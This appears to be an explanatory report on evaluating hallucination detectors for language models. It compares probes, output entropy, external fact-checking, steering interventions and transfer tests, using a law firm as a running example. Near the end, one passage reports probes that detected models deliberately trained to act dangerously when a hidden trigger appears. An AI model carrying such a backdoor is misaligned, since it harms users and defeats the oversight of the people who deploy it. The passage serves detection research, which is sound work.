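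Output confidence is worth including in almost any detector because it takes so little compute, but its value depends on the task. For short trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues found that token entropy had an AUROC of 0.94, slightly better than a linear probe's 0.92. For invented details in long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the probe scored 0.87 and entropy 0.71. Developers can use a small labelled sample to decide how much weight to give each score. If the detector has to act before the model writes anything, a probe has an advantage over measures that need the finished answer.

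External checking depends least on the model's activations, so it protects best against changes in them. But it takes a lot of work, because a single sentence can contain many claims that each need several searches. It can also make mistakes. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their search-based labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details.

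Using a probe to decide which answers to check saves money, but the checker can then catch only the errors the probe flags. In the opening example, even a perfect checker would see only 200 of the 1,000 errors in the new area. Also sending the checker a random sample of unflagged answers would show that the probe is missing errors and supply labels for recalibrating it.

Blocking flagged answers is harder to justify than reviewing them. The best probes in Obeso and colleagues' study detected about 70% of invented details in long answers at a 10% false-alarm rate, performance they consider insufficient for production. When they made a model stop answering whenever the probe's score was high, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of its correct answers.

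### When an intervention test is worth its cost

If the firm plans to use the signal to change the model's answers, it needs to run an intervention test. A detector's AUROC is a poor guide to whether steering will help, and *Detection Without Correction* recommends testing steering separately on each model. The firm needs to count new errors as well as corrected ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, and steering corrects 40% of wrong answers but spoils 5% of right ones. Applied to all 10,000, it would correct 400 answers and spoil 450.

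Steering only flagged answers would be much safer on familiar questions. If steering worked equally well on flagged and unflagged answers, it would correct 320 wrong answers and spoil 45 right ones. In the new area, it would correct 80 and spoil about 68, because most of the flagged answers there are right. An intervention that still works can therefore lose nearly all of its benefit when detection fails, so the firm would have to test both the detector and the intervention in the new setting.

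The other good reason to intervene is to rule out a superficial cue, although changing the inputs can often do this with less effort. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, built probes that detect whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. When all the negative examples came from before the relevant event, elapsed time alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.950. Taking negatives from both before and after the event reduced this to 0.527, while the probes still scored 0.733–0.905 across seven models.

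They also kept the video frames identical and changed only the question, which reversed the probe's verdict in 66% of pairs, so the verdict must depend on the question. The law firm could similarly compare two answers that differ only in the filing deadline. If the detector gives both the same score, it is probably responding to something other than the error.

Intervening on activations is more useful when the cue is hard to isolate in the text. If removing a suspected direction for answer length leaves the detector's AUROC unchanged on new questions, the detector probably does not depend on that direction. Showing that the detector's own direction affects answers is less conclusive, because Marks and Tegmark's direction for probable text also changed truth judgements.

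If the firm only wants to flag answers for review, a held-out transfer test is a better use of its effort. The firm would score answers from the new area without refitting the detector, have lawyers mark a random sample, and compare the detector's performance with that of output confidence. With 400 answers, 40 of them wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.05, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful detector from one near chance. An intervention test on the same 400 questions would be much less decisive. By the earlier calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the net change in errors would extend about 2 percentage points either side, as large as many reported effects.

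### When no labels for the new setting can exist

A transfer test requires someone who can tell right answers from wrong ones in the new setting. Such a test may be impossible if the model answers questions that no available expert can judge, or if the failure is too dangerous to wait for examples. The case for causal understanding is much stronger in these situations, because without labels a firm can trust its detector only if it has reason to think the link between signal and error will persist. Unlike a correlation in old data, knowing how the error arises might provide that reason.

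The firm can also run some causal tests without labels. It could ablate the signal in the new setting and see whether the model's answers still change. If they don't, the signal may have lost its earlier role. If they do, the firm still won't know whether the changed answers are better, or whether the new setting has introduced other causes of error.

Detectors can sometimes work without causal validation. In the first of its Alignment Notes, Anthropic described probes for models that researchers had trained to behave dangerously when a hidden trigger appeared. The probes used generic pairs of contrasting prompts, with no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour, and had AUROCs above 99%. But the researchers could measure this accuracy only because they had planted the behaviour and knew when it occurred. An operator without that knowledge could not have distinguished these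 probes from ones that failed. Planted behaviour may also be easier to detect than a fault that arises by accident.

The law firm's labels are more often delayed than unobtainable. A court may later settle a question that the firm's lawyers could not answer with confidence. If the firm has stored the model's answers and the detector's scores, it can use the ruling to test the detector. Until it has enough of these cases, it should not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that an answer is right.
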